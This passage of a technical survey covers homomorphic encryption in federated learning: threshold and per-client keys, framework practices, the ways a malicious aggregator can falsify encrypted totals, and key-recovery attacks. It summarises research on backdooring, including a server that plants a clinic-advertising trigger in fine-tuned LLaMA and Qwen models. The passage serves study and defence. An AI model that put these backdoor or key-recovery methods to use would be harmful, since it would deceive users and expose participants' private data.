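The published values add up to 916 modulo 1000, and the pair (916, 417) is the joint public key. The matching secret key is $3 - 2 + 4 = 5$, which no client can compute from what it knows.

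Encryption works as it does with an ordinary public key. If the clients choose $u = 1, -1, 2$, $e_0 = 1, -1, 2$ and $e_1 = 1, 1, -1$, their ciphertexts are (77, 418), (363, 584) and (194, 833). The aggregator adds them and gets (634, 835).

Someone with the whole key would compute $634 + 835 \times 5$. The clients do this together, with each one multiplying 835 by its own secret, adding fresh noise and publishing the result, called a partial decryption. With noise of 2, −3 and 2, the partial decryptions are 507, 327 and 342 modulo 1000. Adding all three to 634 gives 1810, or 810 modulo 1000. Dividing 810 by 40 gives 20.25, which rounds to the correct sum, 20.

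Without the fresh noise, client 1 would publish 505, and anyone who knows 835 could work out that its secret is 3. Real schemes need far more noise than this, because partial decryptions can reveal the key in subtler ways. Whoever collects all the partial decryptions learns the total, so the clients can hide the total from the aggregator by sending their partial decryptions only to each other. An aggregator that colludes with clients 1 and 2 still lacks $s_3$. It could guess $s_3$ in this toy example, but in a real scheme $s_3$ is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients, too many to guess.

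Splitting the key gives dishonest clients a new way to cheat. If client 1 adds 40 to its partial decryption and publishes 547, the total comes out as 21, and nothing in the numbers looks wrong. Hosseini and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every party follows the protocol.

### Decrypting when clients are missing

Decryption in the scheme so far needs every client that helped make the key. If client 3 goes offline, nobody can supply its partial decryption, and the round is lost. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this with Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares so that any $k$ of them can recover it, while $k-1$ reveal nothing.

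Suppose any two of the three clients should be able to decrypt. During setup, each client picks a random line whose value at $x = 0$ is its secret. Client 1 picks $3 + x$, client 2 $-2 + 4x$ and client 3 $4 + 2x$. Each gives client 1 the value of its line at $x = 1$, client 2 the value at $x = 2$, and client 3 the value at $x = 3$. Adding the values it receives, client 1 gets $4 + 2 + 6 = 12$, client 2 gets $5 + 6 + 8 = 19$ and client 3 gets $6 + 10 + 10 = 26$. These three totals lie on the line $5 + 7x$, whose value at $x = 0$ is the joint secret key, 5.

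Two points fix a line, so clients 1 and 2 could compute the key as $2 \times 12 - 19 = 5$. They don't need to. Client 1 publishes $835 \times 2 \times 12$, which is 40 modulo 1000, and client 2 publishes $835 \times (-19)$, which is 135, each with some noise. Leaving the noise aside, $634 + 40 + 135 = 809$, which again decrypts to 20. Client 3's score is in the sum even though client 3 has gone. (For some pairs the weights are fractions, so real schemes calculate modulo primes, where division always works.)

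All clients must be online for the one-time setup, but after that any $k$ of them are enough. Hosseini and colleagues also describe an extension for clients that join later. They compared their scheme with running a new setup in every round with whichever clients are present, and found that the repeated setup had more overhead.

PriVeriFL-B uses the same idea with Paillier, and its clients generate the key shares together. Wang and colleagues timed it with 120 clients and a threshold of 20. With these settings, decryption still works if up to 100 clients drop out. The aggregator learns nothing from colluding with 19 clients, but with 20 it can decrypt everything. A higher threshold would make collusion harder but allow fewer clients to drop out.

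Encrypting a million parameters on one processor thread took about 74 seconds, practically the same as in PriVeriFL-A. Decryption took 858 seconds, compared with 21 in PriVeriFL-A. That is about 43 seconds per share, so the total probably covers all 20 clients, who could work in parallel. The partial decryptions add up to about 86 MB, compared with 4.3 MB for the encrypted update.

The protection against 19 colluders covers only the two decimal digits of each parameter that PriVeriFL encrypts with Paillier. By Wang and colleagues' own account, a single client can break PriVeriFL-A, so their security proof for PriVeriFL-B cannot cover collusion in A. They argue that the proof covers A because B does everything A does and more.

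### Giving the shares to a committee

Shares of the decryption key can go to a committee instead of to all the clients. *A Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption Approach to Confidential Federated Kaplan–Meier Survival Analysis* (Veeraragavan, Boudko and Nygård, 2024) describes a system that does this so that many sites can compute one survival curve. For each point in time, every site counts the patients still under observation and the events, such as deaths, and encrypts both counts with a threshold version of CKKS. A coordinator adds the ciphertexts, and enough committee members to meet the threshold then partially decrypt the sums.

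Who sees the decrypted counts depends on who combines the partial decryptions. If the committee does, the coordinator sees only ciphertexts. If the coordinator does, it can briefly see the total counts. In both cases the sites receive only the finished curve. A site that knew the totals could subtract its own counts to get the combined counts of the others. When Veeraragavan and colleagues simulated a system that shares plain totals, every site could recover those counts exactly, and with two sites that means the other site's data.

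The encrypted system's results matched those of an ordinary calculation on pooled data to within about one part in a hundred million, for 60,000 synthetic breast cancer patients spread over up to 500 sites. Decryption traffic grows with the size of the committee, which is a reason to keep the committee small, but a dishonest coordinator would then have fewer people to persuade to collude.

Some systems use threshold encryption but still assume that participants do not collude. *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics* (2026) makes this assumption and also assumes an honest-but-curious server. It generates new keys every round because an attacker who collects partial decryptions from changing groups of clients may be able to cancel the noise and recover key shares.

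### A separate key for each client

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues avoid a joint public key by having each client encrypt under its own secret key. If all clients use the same random number $a$, the sum of their ciphertexts is an encryption under the sum of their keys.

Suppose $a = 417$, the keys are 12, 45 and 30, and the noise is 2, −1 and 3. For the scores 4, 7 and 9, the clients send $b_i = 40 m_i + e_i - a s_i \bmod 1000$, which gives 158, 514 and 853. The aggregator adds these modulo 1000 and gets 525. The keys add up to 87, and $525 + 417 \times 87$ is 804 modulo 1000. Dividing 804 by 40 and rounding gives 20, the sum of the scores.

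The clients have to supply $417 \times 87$ without revealing their own parts of it. If client 1 published $417 \times 12$, which is 4 modulo 1000, the aggregator could add it to 158, divide the resulting 162 by 40 and round to get the score of 4. To prevent this, each client splits its key into random pieces during setup, one for every client, and each client adds up the pieces it receives. The resulting shares might be 640, 215 and 232, which still add up to 87 modulo 1000, but none of them can decrypt any one client's ciphertext. Multiplied by 417, they give 880, 655 and 744 modulo 1000, which add up to 279 modulo 1000, the same as $417 \times 87$.

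This protects a client even if a semi-honest aggregator colludes with all the other clients. Clients can also generate $a$ from a shared seed instead of sending it, which roughly halves the upload. Since each client knows the noise in its own ciphertext, the clients can cancel it together during decryption, so they avoid the large noise that joint-key schemes need. *Operator-Theoretic Framework for Gradient-Free Federated Learning* (2025) reports the same collusion limit (all but one participant) for multi-key fully homomorphic encryption, which can also multiply encrypted values.

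When clients encrypt with separate keys, a dropout can make the decrypted result wrong. Suppose client 3 never sends its ciphertext, but all three clients then help to decrypt. The aggregator's sum is $158 + 514 = 672$, and adding 279 gives 951, which decrypts to 24 instead of 11. A missing upload doesn't cause this error with a joint key, because every ciphertext uses the same key. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues suggest repeating their short setup each round with the clients that are present, though a client that leaves mid-round would still spoil that round. Hosseini and colleagues report that an earlier multi-key scheme by Ma and colleagues also fails when a client drops out, and needs new keys whenever one joins.

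Separate keys seem the best choice for a few hospitals with reliable servers, since they give the strongest protection and the smallest messages. A larger group with some members often offline would do better with a decryption threshold well below the number of clients.

### What widely used frameworks do

The shared key is the weakest of these arrangements against collusion, but the most clearly documented in hospital software. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* describes version 4.0 of the Clara Train toolkit, which uses the CKKS scheme and gives the keys to each hospital but not to the server. In a test with a model that outlines the spleen in CT scans, encrypting the full model added 16% to 20% to the training time. Each message grew from 19 MB to 283 MB, or about 15 times, compared with roughly three times when the parameters are tuned for a plain sum.

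NVIDIA's general framework, FLARE, uses the same default settings. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.lighter.impl.he* (2021), a setup tool generates one CKKS key and copies it, including the secret part, into every client's startup kit. The server's kit omits the secret part. NVIDIA's current reference page, *nvflare.lighter.impl.he module*, describes the same tool.

According to NVIDIA's security overview, a project administrator runs this tool and may send out the kits by file transfer or email. The administrator therefore also handles the secret key. If the administrator's organisation also runs the server, the clients have to trust it not to keep a copy. NVIDIA presents the encryption as a defence against a malicious or compromised server, but it works only while that server has neither the administrator's copy of the key nor any client's.

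FLARE also supports XGBoost, a popular method that builds decision trees from histograms of gradients. If the clients hold the same kinds of data on different people, they encrypt their histograms with CKKS, the server adds them, and every client decrypts the total, as NVIDIA's *Secure Federated XGBoost Design* describes. NVIDIA's *NVFlare XGBoost User Guide* requires at least three clients, because with two, each could deduce the other's histogram. Even with more clients, the total can reveal how the combined data are distributed, and NVIDIA's *Federated Learning for XGBoost* lists this as an unsolved risk. (For data split by feature, FLARE uses Paillier, and the party that has the labels decrypts.)

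IBM's federated learning service also shares one key among the clients, but generates a new one for each experiment. According to IBM's *Applying homomorphic encryption for security and privacy*, only the participating parties get the private key, and the service can compute only a simple average. Each party needs a 4,096-bit RSA key to take part in the key distribution, so the encryption is probably only as safe as RSA. IBM has deprecated its federated learning feature and plans to remove it.

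FATE, an open-source platform started by the Chinese bank WeBank, has a coordinator called the Arbiter. FATE's *Federated Logistic Regression* describes the Arbiter as a third party that holds a private key for each participant. According to Intel's *Accelerating Secure Compute for the FATE Framework*, the Arbiter also generates and distributes the public keys.

When clients hold the same features for different people, the Arbiter also combines their models. FATE hides the individual models from the Arbiter with random masks. It uses Paillier only for logistic regression, in an optional mode where a client computes gradients without seeing the plain model. This encryption can't protect the client from the Arbiter, which has the key. For neural networks, FATE 2.0 offers federated averaging with secure aggregation. Flower's protocols, described in its *Secure Aggregation Protocols*, also rely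 on masking, so they have no long-lived decryption key that a client could leak.

### Who checks the aggregator in practice?

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *FATE*, report that WeBank and Tencent built a stroke prediction model on the FATE platform and put it on Tencent's cloud so that several hospitals could train it together. They also list a financial data network and a credit scoring project among its uses. Their security definition assumes that all parties are honest but curious, and requires that a semi-honest server learn only the combined parameters. It does not cover a server that returns incorrect parameters.

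NVIDIA's FLARE security overview lists "computation integrity", including honest execution of the protocol, among the critical concerns in federated learning. But it does not list computation integrity among the areas FLARE addresses, such as access control and infrastructure security. The closest feature FLARE offers is a server that runs inside a trusted execution environment, which NVIDIA recommends mainly to prevent leaks.

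Liu and colleagues, NVIDIA and IBM describe no way for clients to check an encrypted sum, and no live deployment that includes such a check. PriVeriFL includes a check, but Wang and colleagues tested it on a desktop computer.

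## How can a malicious aggregator falsify an encrypted sum?

The aggregator chooses the ciphertext that the clients decrypt, no matter who holds the decryption key. In the Paillier example, it receives 88, 1097 and 709 and should return their product modulo 1225, which is 824 and decrypts to 20. To raise the total by 5, it can compute $36^5 \bmod 1225 = 176$, an encryption of 5 without a random factor, and return $824 \times 176 \bmod 1225 = 474$ instead. The clients then get 25.

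| What the aggregator does | Ciphertext it returns | Total the clients see |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the three scores correctly | 824 | 20 |
| Adds 5 | 474 | 25 |
| Leaves out the second client | 1142 | 13 |
| Counts the third client twice | 1116 | 29 |
| Leaves out the first client and counts the third twice | 1182 | 25 |
| Replaces the second client's ciphertext with an old one, 22 | 624 | 15 |

All six ciphertexts are valid because the aggregator made them with the operations it is supposed to use. It did not need the secret key and did not learn that the true total was 20.

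Splitting the key among the clients does not prevent this. In the threshold example, the aggregator's sum was the pair (634, 835). Suppose it adds 120, three times the scale of 40, to the first number. The clients multiply only the 835 by their secrets, so their partial decryptions don't change, and the total comes to 930. Dividing by 40 and rounding gives 23 instead of 20.

Giving each client its own key prevents some of these changes. If the aggregator leaves out a ciphertext or counts a client twice, it spoils the result in a way it can't control, just as a missing upload does. For a long vector, the result would look like noise. But the aggregator can still add 120 to the sum of 525, and the clients will again get 23. It can also claim that a client has dropped out and have the others repeat the setup without that client.

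Designers of encrypted systems often assume that the aggregator follows the protocol. *FedML-HE*, for example, assumes a semi-honest adversary. In *HE-OFT*, a system for jointly fine-tuning a classifier that stays encrypted, Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026) let the server pool what it sees with some clients, but not deviate from the protocol. They explain that a deviating server could present any ciphertext for decryption, such as part of the secret classifier, and the clients could not tell it from a legitimate request. They prove that clients who decrypt what the server presents in this way need an honest server.

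### Leaving clients out and changing their weights

To leave out a client, the aggregator only needs to know which ciphertext that client sent. Suppose ten hospitals test a diagnostic model sold by the company that runs the aggregator. At each of nine hospitals, the model finds 90 tumours and misses 10. At the tenth, which treats harder cases, it finds 60 and misses 40. The model's detection rate is 87% across all ten hospitals, but 90% without the tenth. The company can't read the counts, but it may well know which hospital gets the harder cases, and therefore which ciphertext to leave out.

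In systems such as PriVeriFL-A, where the aggregator itself announces whose updates it included, it can easily leave out a hospital's update and claim that the hospital dropped out. The hospital knows that it sent an update, but the others can't tell whether the update was suppressed or late. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) therefore covers an aggregator that dishonestly drops honest users in its security analysis.

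Omission can also break secrecy. If the aggregator leaves out every client except the first and returns 88 as the "total", the clients decrypt it and get that client's score, 4. The aggregator learns the score too if it sees the results. In designs where some clients add random noise to blur the total, it could leave out only the noise.

An aggregator needs no more knowledge to change the weights than to omit a client. In PriVeriFL, the server can change the exponent that sets a client's weight. Counting the third client twice gives a sum of 29, and dividing by three gives an average of 9.67, higher than any of the scores. The clients can't notice this because each knows only its own score, but someone who knew that no score exceeds 9 would. A more careful aggregator can keep the weights adding up to three by dropping the first client and counting the third twice, which gives a believable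 average of 8.33.

Both methods skew the result towards some clients' data. In *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, Bottoni and colleagues warn that an aggregator could bias a model towards unfair outcomes or ignore certain clients or groups of users.

### Adding values and inventing clients

To add a value of its own, the aggregator needs the public key, the scale and the order in which clients pack their numbers, but not the total. If sums of 20 and 13 are packed as 020013, adding 000005 changes the second sum to 18 and leaves the first unchanged.

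An aggregator that has the public key can also discard the clients' ciphertexts and encrypt a result of its choice. This gives it exact control over the outcome, but it needs a rough idea of what result the clients expect. If clients encrypt under their own secret keys, the aggregator can only shift the true total by an amount it knows, without learning the resulting total.

The aggregator can also add values to the sum by inventing clients, and *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that a malicious server could create any number of them. The sum is still arithmetically correct, so checking the addition won't expose the fake clients. They also threaten secrecy in the same way as colluding clients.

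### Old ciphertexts and skipped work

A ciphertext stays valid as long as its key does, so the aggregator can save it and reuse it later. Suppose the second client's score in the previous round was 2, encrypted with the random value 8 as 22. If the aggregator uses 22 in place of 1097, it returns $88 \times 22 \times 709 \bmod 1225 = 624$, and the clients decrypt this to $4 + 2 + 9 = 15$. The aggregator only needs to know which round each ciphertext belongs to. It can replay old model updates to slow training, or to keep counting a hospital that has withdrawn from the project.

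*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning from Partial Decryption Verifiable Threshold Multi-Client Functional Encryption* (Wang, Han and Meng, 2025) lists replay as a weakness of federated systems based on homomorphic encryption. It uses a different kind of encryption, in which ciphertexts combine only if they carry the same label. Each round has its own label, so ciphertexts from earlier rounds can't be combined with current ones. Generating new keys every round, as MOSAIC-FL does for another reason, would also make old ciphertexts useless.

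Wang, Han and Meng also warn that an aggregator might return random values to avoid computing the sum. Clients would probably notice, since a random ciphertext decrypts to nonsense. An aggregator could save work with less risk of detection by adding only some of the ciphertexts or resending the previous round's total.

The aggregator's incentive to skip work depends on the encryption. With plain BFV or CKKS, adding the clients' vectors is so fast that skipping some would save almost no time. In the hybrid scheme with the PASTA cipher, converting a single client's update takes the server many minutes even for a tiny model, so a cloud provider paid a fixed price per round would have a reason to convert fewer updates than it claimed.

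### Different results for different clients

Clients usually communicate only through the aggregator, so it can send them different sums. For example, it could tell the first client that the second has dropped out and return the ciphertext 1142, but tell the third client that everyone took part and return 824. The first client would decrypt 13 and the third 20. Each total is correct for the participants the aggregator reported, so even a perfect check of the addition would pass. Anyone who sees both totals can subtract them to get 7, the second client's score.

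*Setup Once, Secure Always* describes a version of this attack in a system with a layer of servers between the users and the aggregator. If the aggregator sends these servers different lists of participants, it may be able to uncover individual users' models. Users detect this by comparing the lists they receive from the servers.

The aggregator can send different results to different clients without any cryptographic knowledge. It could give a competitor a worse model than everyone else, or send one client a model designed to extract its data, which attacks that client's privacy rather than the sum.

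### From a wrong total to a hidden backdoor

The most damaging use of a falsified result is to plant a backdoor, which researchers have tested in simulations. In *DABS*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) presented what they believed was the first backdoor attack by the server. They simulated 100 clients training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The server used public images unrelated to the clients' data to train a tiny network, one unit wide in each layer, to respond strongly to a white patch. Every ten rounds, it overwrote a matching strip of the global model with this network.

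By the end of training, the model put every picture with the patch into the class the server had chosen. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 0.42 percentage points when the clients had similar data, and by 0.17 points when their data differed. Overwriting the strip once, at the end, lowered accuracy by up to 3.3 points, which would be easier to notice.

Sun and colleagues attacked an unencrypted model, but their method could probably work on an encrypted one, since the server can overwrite weights without reading them and needs to know only the model's architecture. With a public key and one parameter per ciphertext, it could replace the chosen ciphertexts with encryptions of its own weights. With packed ciphertexts, it would first have to set the chosen slots to zero by multiplying by a known mask, which CKKS allows if the parameters leave room for a multiplication.

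In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) attacked language models that answer medical, legal and mental health questions. Their server adds up the updates correctly in every round and tampers only with the final model, because later training by honest clients would weaken a backdoor planted earlier. It uses the clients' updates to work out which words their training texts contained, and has another language model write similar questions and answers. Some of the questions end with "Can you suggest a clinic?", and their answers recommend a particular clinic. The server then trains the final model on this text and sends the model to the clients.

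The fully fine-tuned, backdoored LLaMA-3.1-8B models gave the advertisement in 95% to 100% of test cases, and the Qwen3-8B models did so in 75% to 100%. Answers to other questions stayed about as good as before. Ordinary aggregation took roughly nine minutes of server time, and the attack added about an hour and a half.

The server needed to know what the clients' data looked like. When Zhu and colleagues instead trained on questions that a language model had invented without information from the clients, the advertisement appeared in 93% of cases, but the average quality score for ordinary medical answers fell from 7.69 to 4.67 out of 10. With a public medical dataset, the advertisement appeared in only 32% of cases.

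The attack still worked when the server saw only the sum of the updates, as it would with masking. Homomorphic encryption that also hides the sum should stop this form of the attack, because the server could read neither the updates it needs to learn from nor the model it needs to train, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this. The attack is a reason to hide the sum from the aggregator even if the clients don't consider the model confidential.

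None of these works documents a real aggregator falsifying a total. They discuss omission, replay and split results only as threats to defend against, although the arithmetic clearly makes all three possible. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of how often this happens, because clients who can't check the total would see only a plausible number.

Korneev and Ramon (2024) argue in *Sok: Verifiable Cross-Silo FL* that parties that are well-known organisations, such as hospitals, would cheat only in ways that others can't detect, because they care about their reputation and can be held liable. This deterrent therefore depends on how well others can detect cheating.

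### Three claims about the aggregator's work

Rizzini and colleagues set out what an aggregator would have to show. They model training as a log that parties can add to but not change. For each round, the log records which updates clients submitted, which of them the aggregator admitted, what it computed from them and which model it released. Clients write their own submissions to the log, so the aggregator cannot simply deny having received one.

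The aggregator makes three claims about these records:

- *Correct admission*: the admitted updates are exactly those that pass the declared rules, with none added and none left out.
- *Correct aggregation*: the result follows from applying the declared rule to exactly the admitted updates, and the new model follows from the previous one.
- *Non-equivocation*: the aggregator can't show different results to different parties, or at different times, without someone being able to detect it.

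Correct aggregation and correct admission are largely independent claims. In the example, 1142 is the correct sum of the first and third scores, so an aggregator that returns it has aggregated correctly if its list names only those two clients. Only correct admission requires the second client to be on the list. A single proof can cover both claims if it also repeats the admission checks on every update.

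Applied to the misconduct above, the claims divide as follows.

| Misconduct | What rules it out |
|---|---|
| Leaving a client off the list | Correct admission, with non-equivocation so that everyone sees the same list |
| Listing a client but not adding its value | Correct aggregation |
| Changing the weights | Correct aggregation |
| Adding a value of its own | Correct aggregation |
| Inventing clients | None of the three, unless someone else controls who can enrol |
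| Replaying an old ciphertext | Correct admission, if the rules tie each submission to its round |
| Skipping work | Correct aggregation |
| Sending different results | Non-equivocation |

To prevent replay, Rizzini and colleagues rely on a claim by the client that they call uniqueness. The client's evidence includes the round's identifier and the model the round started from, so it fails the admission check in any other round. They found no system that fully solves the problem of invented clients, and suggest verified identities, limits on enrolment or agreements between the participating organisations.

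Existing systems cover these claims unevenly. Of the 13 that Rizzini and colleagues reviewed, 10 address correct aggregation, but only three address non-equivocation, two address correct admission and one addresses uniqueness. A system described as offering "verifiable aggregation" can therefore still let the aggregator choose whose data to include. The reviewers roughly estimate that correct aggregation is the hardest of the four to implement.

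### Who can check

The simplest evidence that an aggregator computed a sum correctly is the clients' ciphertexts. Anyone who has the ciphertexts 88, 1097 and 709 can multiply them and check whether the result is 824, without any key. But for 32 clients with 16.4 million numbers each, as in the tests by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, a checker would have to download about 2.8 GB per round. Publishing the ciphertexts is also unsafe if all clients share one key. Practical schemes therefore use shorter evidence, and they differ in who can check it.

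In many schemes, only the clients can verify the aggregator's result, using secret values they receive during setup. Rizzini and colleagues exclude such schemes from their review partly because a regulator or outside auditor who never received those values can't verify anything, even with a full record of the training. A client that detects fraud may therefore have trouble proving it to anyone else.

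An auditor can check evidence afterward if the system keeps a suitable record. In one design that Rizzini and colleagues describe, secure hardware signs a record of each step, and an auditor later reconstructs how data moved through the rounds to check whether any client's contribution is missing. The auditor has to trust the hardware manufacturer and review the code that ran. The audit can settle a dispute, but it can't stop clients from using a falsified model before it takes place.

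Anyone can check publicly verifiable evidence without holding a secret or trusting a particular hardware manufacturer. Some systems post a mathematical proof to a blockchain, where a program checks it and records the result. Outsiders don't have the decryption key, so a proof meant for them has to be about the ciphertexts or other values that hide the updates.

Liao, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *EIFL* that when a check relies on the clients' secrets, a server that obtains them may be able to forge a result that passes. In VERSA, one of the schemes they discuss, every client holds the same secret vector, so a leak from one client is enough. Their own scheme doesn't depend on hiding such secrets from the server, but it still assumes that clients don't deliberately upload false information to help a malicious server.

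Korneev and Ramon compared 15 verifiable schemes in which a server or blockchain nodes do the aggregation, and none accounts for a client that helps the server get around the check. All 15 treat the server as what Korneev and Ramon call a "forger", which may falsify data but otherwise follows the protocol, rather than as a fully malicious party that may do anything. The schemes therefore don't guarantee detection if the aggregator can enrol a client of its own.

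## How can decrypted results or visible rejections expose the secret key?

An aggregator may return a false total to learn the secret key as well as to corrupt the result. If it can see what the clients decrypt, or only whether they accept it, it may be able to work out the key and then read every client's output.

### How a ciphertext can carry the key

To decrypt a lattice ciphertext $(b, a)$, the key holder removes the product of $a$ and the secret key $s$ from $b$. Papers on key recovery write this as

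$$b - as = m + e \bmod q$$

Here $m$ is the message, already multiplied by the scale, and $e$ is the noise. (The numerical examples above and below flip the sign of $a$, so decryption adds $as$.) In a correctly formed ciphertext, $b$ contains a matching term that cancels $as$. If a server changes $a$ without making the matching change to $b$, the decrypted result contains a leftover term that depends on the key.

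In the threshold example, the modulus was 1000, the scale 40, the public key (916, 417) and the joint secret key 5, which no client knew. The public key is itself an encryption of zero, since $916 + 417 \times 5 = 3001$, which is 1 modulo 1000, and that 1 is noise. The aggregator can add 40 to the second number and present (916, 457) as the total. The clients then compute $916 + 457 \times 5 = 3201$, or 201 modulo 1000, and divide by 40 to get 5.025, which rounds to the secret key. In a real scheme, $s$ is a polynomial whose coefficients are usually −1, 0 or 1, and one decryption can return all of them. If the aggregator also adds a fresh encryption of zero, nobody without the key can tell the ciphertext from a correctly computed one.

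Paillier's scheme has no room for this trick. Every number below $n^2$ that shares no factor with $n$ is a genuine encryption of exactly one message, so there are no malformed ciphertexts to craft. (An aggregator can still pass off one client's ciphertext as the total.)

IND-CPA doesn't rule out such attacks, because its adversary never sees a decrypted result. In a stronger game, IND-CCA2, the adversary can request the decryption of any ciphertext except its target, the one it is trying to break. No homomorphic scheme is secure in this game, because the adversary can add an encryption of 1 to the target, request the decryption of the result and subtract 1. The weaker IND-CCA1 game allows requests only before the adversary receives its target. Some homomorphic schemes are secure in this game, but according to *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023),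 many of them need even stronger cryptographic tools or are too slow to implement. The usual lattice schemes aren't secure even in this game, because the adversary can use its early requests to recover the secret key.

### Honest sums that reveal their noise

With CKKS, the aggregator may be able to recover the secret key without cheating. In the earlier example, it computed the encrypted sum (289, 305), the key was 123, and CKKS returned 20.1. An aggregator that learns this result multiplies it by 40 to get 804 and knows that $289 + 305s = 804$ modulo 1000. The noise no longer protects $s$, because 804 already includes the noise. Only five keys fit the equation (123, 323, 523, 723 and 923), and the result of another round would usually be enough to identify the right one. BFV would have rounded the result to 20, hiding the noise of 4.

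Li and Micciancio's *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* turned this observation into a practical attack that recovered complete keys from four major libraries (HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE), including from computations of means and variances. In response, Cheon, Hong and Kim (2020) discussed which applications the attack affects and presented an extension to the HEaaN library in *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice*.

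Clients can be attackers too. *Making CKKS More Secure*, from the developers of the open-source encryption library OpenFHE, warns that a data owner who receives the decrypted model may be able to recover the key and read the other owners' data. If all clients share one key, they already have it, so the danger comes from an aggregator that sees the decrypted total. If each client holds only a share of the key, any of them could try to recover the whole key from the decrypted model.

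Li and Micciancio proposed a stricter security definition, now called IND-CPA-D, in which the adversary also sees decryptions of honestly computed ciphertexts. Cryptographers long assumed that exact schemes such as BFV met it automatically. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues recount that later attacks recovered keys from exact schemes too, when decryption sometimes fails.

Suppose an adversary knows that the first client's ciphertext, (871, 417), encrypts 4, and can have sums of copies of it decrypted. The ciphertext's noise is 2, which the adversary doesn't know. BFV rounds correctly as long as the total noise stays below 20, half the scale. Nine copies have noise of 18 and decrypt correctly to 11, since $9 \times 4 = 36$ and results wrap around at 25. Eleven copies have noise of 22 and decrypt to 20, although $11 \times 4 = 44$ should give 19. The adversary can infer that the noise of one copy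 is between 20/11 and 20/9, so it must be 2. Solving $871 + 417s = 162$ modulo 1000 then gives the secret key, 123.

An aggregator never triggers such a failure if it computes only the agreed sum and the modulus leaves ample room for noise. Threshold schemes are more exposed, because participants may see each other's partial decryptions as well as the result. *Unveiling the (in)Security of Threshold FHE-Based Federated Learning* (Bendoukha, Sirdey and colleagues, 2025) examines these attacks.

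### Crafted ciphertexts, decrypted in full

A malicious server that sees decrypted results can avoid this work. In *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption*, Peng (2019) recovered a whole BFV secret key $s$ with one request by submitting the pair $(0, \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the scale, which decrypted to $s$. The attack worked with parameters recommended for SEAL, Microsoft's encryption library.

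A client could easily spot a ciphertext that starts with 0. But Viand and colleagues point out that servers often hold encryptions of key material that look like any other ciphertext. In the BGV scheme, for example, the relinearization key, which a server needs to multiply encrypted values, is an encryption of $s^2$. A system that only adds doesn't need this key, but an attacker can use a shifted public key instead.

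Peng thought it unrealistic to expect that decrypted data would never reach the server, and in federated learning the protocol often sends it there. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) describes software that lets hospitals or other sites fit a statistical model together. In its threshold version, each site sends a partial decryption to the aggregator, which combines them and learns the total in every round. The design depends on all parties following the protocol, as Narasimhan assumes. An aggregator that submitted a shifted public key for decryption in place of the sum could learn the joint key in a single round, then decrypt every contribution it had stored.

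Partial decryptions may also reveal each client's share of the key. If client 1 in the threshold example were asked to decrypt (0, 40), it would return $40 \times 3$ plus its noise, say 122. Dividing by 40 gives 3.05, which rounds to its share, 3. Noise large enough to hide the 3 would also make legitimate totals inaccurate.

### One bit per rejection

Keeping the decrypted total from the server doesn't protect the secret key if the server can tell whether the clients accepted it. Viand and colleagues note that a client that receives nonsense will typically ask for the computation to be rerun or stop cooperating, and the server can infer from either response that decryption failed.

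In *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026) recovered complete CKKS keys from a client's visible rejections. The client decrypts a vector and accepts it only if every entry lies between −1 and 1. The server learns only whether the client accepted.

A naive attacker would guess the entire key $u$ and send $(b + ut, a + t)$ for some large $t$, in the papers' sign convention. If the guess is right, the changes cancel and the client accepts. But a key with $N$ coefficients has $3^N$ possible values. Bian and colleagues test one coefficient at a time instead:

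1. The server shifts the public key, as above, to get an encryption of $s$.
2. It moves the coefficients of $s$ into "slots", the positions in which CKKS normally stores the entries of a vector. This coefficient-to-slot transform requires rotation keys, public keys that let a server rearrange encrypted entries.
3. It multiplies the vector by a mask that is 4 in one slot and 0 elsewhere, and adds a fresh encryption of zero so that no two requests look alike.
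4. It sends the result to the client. If the client rejects it, the coefficient isn't zero, and the server sends a second request with 4 subtracted from that slot to find the sign.

| Key coefficient | Slot in first request | Client's reaction | Slot in second request | Client's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | accepts | not needed | |
| 1 | 4 | rejects | 0 | accepts |
| −1 | −4 | rejects | −8 | rejects |

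With $N = 2^{12}$, the attack took 6,832 requests on average and 30 seconds of computing. With $N = 2^{16}$, it took about 109,000 requests and, at typical precision, 142 minutes. It recovered the full key in all 160 runs. These request counts are within about 5% of the minimum for an attacker that uses only one-bit answers.

To speed up computation, some systems use sparse keys, in which nearly all coefficients are zero. The server can then test many slots at once and halve the group whenever the client rejects. For a key with $N = 2^{16}$ and 128 nonzero coefficients, 1,801 requests were enough to locate them. Ordinary lattice algorithms found their signs from the public key without further requests.

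The server can also add its test to a correctly computed result. If the tested coefficient is zero, the client still receives the correct answer and has no reason to suspect anything.

### Does a system that only adds give the server enough?

The attack by Bian and colleagues requires the client to decrypt whatever the server sends, check the result, and react in a way the server can observe. The server also needs the public encryption key and enough rotation keys for the transform in step 2. Systems usually publish those rotation keys when they use operations that rearrange encrypted entries, such as bootstrapping, which refreshes ciphertexts whose noise has grown too large.

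Federated learning easily meets the conditions that the attack by Bian and colleagues places on the client, who decrypts the aggregator's result every round and may well refuse to continue if the model looks broken. But adding vectors entry by entry requires no rotation keys. In Narasimhan's simplest example, where three sites fit a Poisson model, the setup creates only a context and an ordinary key pair. The attack therefore doesn't work as it stands on such a system, though it might on one that also filters updates or evaluates a model under encryption.

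An older attack by Peng needs only the public key. He considered a messaging app that uses BFV to find out which of a user's contacts have accounts. The app's server learns only whether each decrypted result is zero, and Peng showed that this is enough to recover the key bit by bit.

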